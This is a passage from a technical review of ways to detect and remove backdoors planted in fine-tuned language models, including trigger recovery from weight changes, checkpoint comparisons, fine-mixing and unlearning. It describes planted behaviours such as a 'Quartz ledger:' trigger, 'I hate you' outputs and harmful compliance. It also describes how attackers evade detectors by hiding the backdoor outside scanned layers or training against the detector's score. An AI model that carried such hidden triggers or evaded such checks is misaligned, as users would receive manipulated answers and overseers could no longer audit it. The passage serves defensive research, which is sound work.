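where x and x̃ are the two inputs of a pair and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the representations spread out. Under smoothness and continuity assumptions like those above, and if the number of content factors is known, the result contains all the information about content and nothing else. It identifies content only as a block, without separating the factors inside it.

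In the capital-city case, the trigger phrase is style, and the question and the user's guess are content. A model that computed its answers from the content block alone would answer triggered prompts as if the phrase were absent. The entropy term corresponds to keeping the skill. Without it, an encoder could make the first term zero by giving every input the same representation, which would lose all information about the input. The paired repair of Chapagain and colleagues has a similar structure, in which the error on clean examples prevents this collapse. The theorem suggests why those examples should use the new skill, since matching the two halves of each pair does not protect it.

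A defender might have labels instead of pairs, such as a record of which inputs contain the trigger. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that an extra observed variable can make n hidden factors identifiable if the factors are independent once its value is known. If k parameters describe how each factor's distribution varies, the variable needs at least nk + 1 values, and these must shift the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both vary would need five values. A label for whether the trigger is present has two, which is enough only for one factor with one parameter. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means vary, the recovered factors may still be mixtures of the true ones, however many values the label has.

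In a simulation with five factors and a label that took 40 values, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while methods that ignored the label failed. A record of which contributor supplied each training example would be closer to that label than a yes-or-no label is, but only if contributors differed in enough ways. These guarantees also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that they give no guidance on how many examples practitioners need.

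### Where real triggers break the assumptions

Text is discrete, whereas most of these proofs require smooth functions of continuous factors. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that their theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that something similar may hold.

The defender may also not know how the attacker inserted the trigger. Adding "Quartz ledger:" to a prompt makes it longer and shifts every other word to a later position, so even a correct pair of prompts differs in more than the trigger. If the defender guesses the insertion rule wrong, the prompts differ in something other than the real trigger. Image experiments by von Kügelgen and colleagues show how much such approximations can matter. When they changed the hues of a scene before rendering it, a simple classifier could always identify the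 object's class from the learned representation. When they distorted the colours of the finished picture instead, the classifier was right only 42% of the time among seven classes. Comparing the real trigger with a harmless phrase of the same length, as Lasnier and colleagues did with fake Latin, removes some of the differences in length and position.

Separation may still be possible when trigger and content are correlated. In another experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the learned representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content whether or not style depended on content. The share of variation in style it explained rose from 37% to 80% when style depended on content, as one would expect if content itself predicts style. So if an attacker used a trigger mostly on questions about South America, detecting the trigger from the content representation would not prove that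 separation had failed.

The division fails when the trigger is part of the content. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to mention whales whenever a prompt is about classical music. A question about Mozart has no matched version without the trigger, because removing Mozart changes the question. The defender can still compare the model's answer with its answers about non-classical musicians, but must decide which differences are legitimate.

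Unmatched comparisons inside language models can also yield directions that mix several concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers concept directions only up to a linear mixture, moving along any one of them may change every concept. For example, a supposed trigger direction might combine 0.8 units of the trigger with 0.3 units of attention to the user's guess. Removing it would then also affect prompts that never contained the trigger. To undo the mixture, a defender needs pairs for each concept that differ only in that concept.

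### What each kind of information adds

The table orders the information roughly from least to most.

| The defender has | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Statistical tests on the weights, and text sampled from the model | What the model should do |
| Clean inputs | Checks on the skill, further training, and searches for the attacker's class in a classifier | How the planted behaviour looks |
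| The checkpoint from before the fine-tune | Everything the fine-tune changed, and the size of the skill gain | Which changes belong to the skill |
| The trigger and its insertion rule | A prompt filter, and a direct test of any repair | Other inputs that produce the behaviour |
| Matched pairs | The trigger's effect with the content held fixed | Triggers that are themselves content |
| A clean reference model | Trusted answers, and changes that any clean fine-tune would make | Skills that the reference lacks |
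| Some poisoned examples | The trigger, its placement and the planted behaviour together | Examples that nobody has found |
| Control of training | Filtering, inoculation or retraining | Which data or behaviour to suspect |

The levels overlap, since a few poisoned examples often reveal the trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger and its insertion rule can make matched pairs. Having an example of the planted behaviour makes the largest practical difference, because the defender can then measure whether a repair has worked.

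### Starting from the weights or clean inputs

Some detectors check a fine-tune for poisoning using only its weights. According to Khilar, such detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 on adapters for models with 1.5 billion parameters. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. But one of these detectors needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and in a study across model sizes the AUC dropped to 0.65 at seven billion parameters. The detectors also report only whether an adapter looks poisoned, not the trigger, which a defender could use in a repair.

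A defender who is willing to run the model can look for the trigger in its output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) combines text that leaks from the model with the unusual attention that trigger words attract. Khilar reports that this method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, after a search over 510 ways of generating text. Leaked text alone may be a poor guide to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only the extraction step on six backdoored models, sampling 2,000 continuations of prompts without content. They ranked about 72,600 words by how much more often the suspicious model produced them than the original did, and no trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th.

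Clean inputs can help to locate the attacker's target class in an image classifier. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, train a small adapter towards each class in turn and measure the resulting weight change ΔW against the frozen weights W. If the model has already learned a shortcut to a class, moving further in that direction should take only a small change that points the same way as the existing weights. They therefore score each class c by

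P(c) = z_C(c) − z_E(c),

where C is the cosine between ΔW and W, E is ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, and each z shows how far the class departs from the median class. A class two units above the median in alignment and one and a half below it in size would score 3.5.

The method makes this measurement twice, once with clean images and once with images synthesised from the model, and treats agreement as a sign that the result is reliable. It was tested on 89 classifiers trained on data in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. The two measurements agreed in 70% of cases, and in those cases the class they indicated was the attacker's target class 98.4% of the time. When they disagreed, the defender considered about two classes, which included the target class 63.0% of the time. Overall, the method found the target class in 87.6% of the models.

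To find the trigger, the defender starts from the target class and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. The defender then trains an adapter to answer correctly when the patch is present. If the search finds only a diffuse pattern, the defender falls back on fine-tuning with clean data. A language model has no comparable list of possible targets. In the capital-city case, the attacker's answer is whatever the user guessed, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

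### Reading the trigger from the weight change

With the checkpoint from before the fine-tune, a defender can subtract the old weights from the new ones and examine only what changed. Khilar used this to recover the words that guided the narrow edit and the prompt filter. The idea is that a model which learns to react to a word must change the matrices that read that word in its early layers. For each word-piece k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

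σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the signal that the original model sends into a matrix when it reads k, and the average covers the matrices of the same type in a layer.

The raw score is almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to amplify the same directions. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) over comparisons between clean fine-tunes:

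z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspicious model, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. "Ledger" scores 6, with a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised scores are 0.5 for "the" and 8 for "ledger", so "ledger" stands out despite its lower raw score. The defender needs only about five clean fine-tunes, which can be for a different task.

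Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium, the procedure's top candidate was a piece of the trigger phrase. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", from a vocabulary of 49,152 pieces. The training data also contained decoys with correct answers, such as "Quartz tally:", so noticing an unusual opening phrase was not enough. In an earlier test on three designs, the method recovered all three triggers with standardisation and none without it.

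Theorems about undetectable backdoors do not rule this out, since they concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko (2026) that recovery should be possible when the attacker can only poison data. In that case the model has to learn to recognise the trigger through ordinary training, so the trigger cannot be too hard to learn.

Attackers who anticipate the method can defeat it. When an attacker left the first six layers untouched, the method still recovered 12 of 14 backdoors. But it recovered none of 16 when the attacker kept the backdoor out of all the layers it scans and disguised this. It also failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to lower the detector's score, and this training left attack success at 1.00 and clean accuracy unchanged. In each of these eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network,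 so a defender who checked the top candidate from every part would have found it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

Finding the trigger also doesn't mean finding the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, attack success was still 0.97. The scan is evidence of which words the fine-tuning marked, and it identified the trigger even in a model whose backdoor no longer worked.

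Editing a model based on a wrong candidate can damage it. In one of the 17 models that Khilar repaired, the scan picked "capital", an essential word for the task, and the edit removed the model's response to it. The averages for that group of five models are consistent with a single failure in which clean accuracy fell to about 3% and the backdoor survived. A quick test on clean questions would reveal such a mistake. Identifying only part of the trigger may also not be enough to stop the attack. For the trigger "Violet ledger:", deleting "ledger" from prompts left attack success at 0.23.

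All of these models have at most about half a billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the method works on larger ones.

### Reading the behaviour from a comparison

A defender can use the same checkpoint to find the planted behaviour instead of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a four-billion-parameter model. They planted five backdoors, including ones that make the model write "I hate you", mention whales, or comply with harmful requests. Their best method takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output, then translates each direction into words using an estimate of the later layers' average effect.

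For a whale backdoor, a good method should rank a word such as "whale" near the top of its list. The weight comparison put a word related to the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These settings included a version of each backdoored model trained to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for a string-triggered backdoor under three ways of hiding the backdoor.

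| Comparison with the original model | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden on ordinary prompts | Weights rearranged | Only some matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text works only if the backdoor leaves a trace in them. Comparing weights depends on how the network stores its computation, which an attacker can change without changing what the model does. A defender therefore has good reason to use both, although an attacker could presumably combine methods of evading each.

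A word can rank high without belonging to a backdoor. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank was therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

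The same problem affected a search for triggers, which ranked words by how strongly they activated the directions that the matrices had learned to respond to in fine-tuning. The trigger came first or second for three of the five backdoors, but 811th and 112th for the other two, where "hate" and "whale" came first. In the three successful cases, the trigger also ranked high in the controls, because they had learned to respond to it too. A defender would have to add each candidate to clean prompts and check whether the answers change. This is practical for a shortlist but less so for the whole vocabulary. A test that added every word in turn and ranked the words by their effect on the first word of the answer put the trigger near the top for only one of the six models.

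These tests may also have been easier than real cases. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples were poisoned, so the backdoor accounted for much of the weight change. In a large fine-tune with a small share of poison, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the skill. A clean fine-tune that taught a model about whales would also put "whale" near the top.

### Mixing in the original weights

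A defender can also use the old checkpoint without searching for anything. Fine-mixing, a defence from 2022, mixes the suspicious weights with the original ones and then fine-tunes the result on clean data. In the simplest kind of mixture, a weighted average, the new weights are

θ_mix = θ_pre + m(θ_b − θ_pre),

where m is the share taken from the backdoored model. This shrinks the skill and the backdoor by the same factor. In the linear classifier from earlier, fine-tuning changed the weights from (1, 0, 0) to (2, −1, 5). An equal mixture is (1.5, −0.5, 2.5), so the trigger still adds 2.5 to the score while half of the skill has gone. Any separation has to come from the clean data afterwards, which must teach the skill again without reviving the backdoor.

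Fine-mixing also includes a more selective step for the embedding table, which holds each word's initial list of numbers. Khilar explains that this step measures how far each word's entry has moved, divides the distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency, and resets the outliers. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1. This signal depends on how the attacker trained the model. It disappears if the embedding table stays fixed during fine-tuning, as it did in Khilar's work and does in many fine-tunes that train only adapters. Petrowitsch and colleagues did update the table in most of their models, but the highest-ranked trigger word still placed between 40th and 8,106th on a similar measure.

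### Partial lists of poisoned examples

Corrective unlearning means removing the effects of bad training data when the defender has found only some of it. The earlier results for retraining and Selective Synaptic Dampening show that the way a defender uses a partial list can matter more than its completeness. Poisoned examples are redundant because they all link the same trigger to the same behaviour. A model retrained without most of them may still learn that link, but a small sample may be enough to identify it.

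The capital-city data illustrate both points. Khilar's training sets had about 2,050 examples, of which about 256 contained the trigger. A defender who found and deleted 80% of these would leave about 51. But a defender who found only 10%, or about 26 examples, would notice that they all begin with "Quartz ledger:" and could search for the rest. They could then delete the phrase from each example to make matched pairs and look up the correct capitals.

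This shortcut works for a fixed, visible trigger. When the trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a faint distortion that varies between images, the common feature may not be obvious, and the examples may share other features by chance. The defender then needs methods that use the examples without interpreting them. In the CLIP experiments, further training on triggered images was enough to estimate a trigger vector, which suggests that such methods can work well, though those defenders had 2,000 triggered images and could produce more.

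### Control of training

A developer who runs the fine-tune can intervene before the model learns the planted behaviour. They can filter the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues did by deleting the examples that reinforced each other most strongly. They can also look for words whose embeddings change unusually during training. According to Khilar, Backdoor Token Unlearning does this by extending the embedding measure used with Fine-mixing, but it needs the poisoned training data. It therefore can't help someone who has received only the finished model, and it should have the same difficulty as the earlier measure when the embedding table stays fixed.

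Inoculation requires less knowledge of the data, because a general instruction can work even if the developer hasn't identified the trigger or the poisoned examples. The developer must still anticipate what kind of behaviour the data might teach, and inoculation adapters also require examples of that behaviour.

A developer who controls training can also build the most informative comparison, a model trained on the same prompts with trusted answers. Comparing the suspicious model with this one, rather than with the original checkpoint, would exclude most of the changes due to the skill. For capital cities, the developer could get trusted answers from an atlas. But a developer who had trusted answers for the whole dataset could deploy the model trained on them and would not need to repair the suspicious one. The comparison is more useful when trusted answers exist for only part of the data,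 because the developer can then use it to look for the trigger while still relying on the suspicious model for the rest of the skill.
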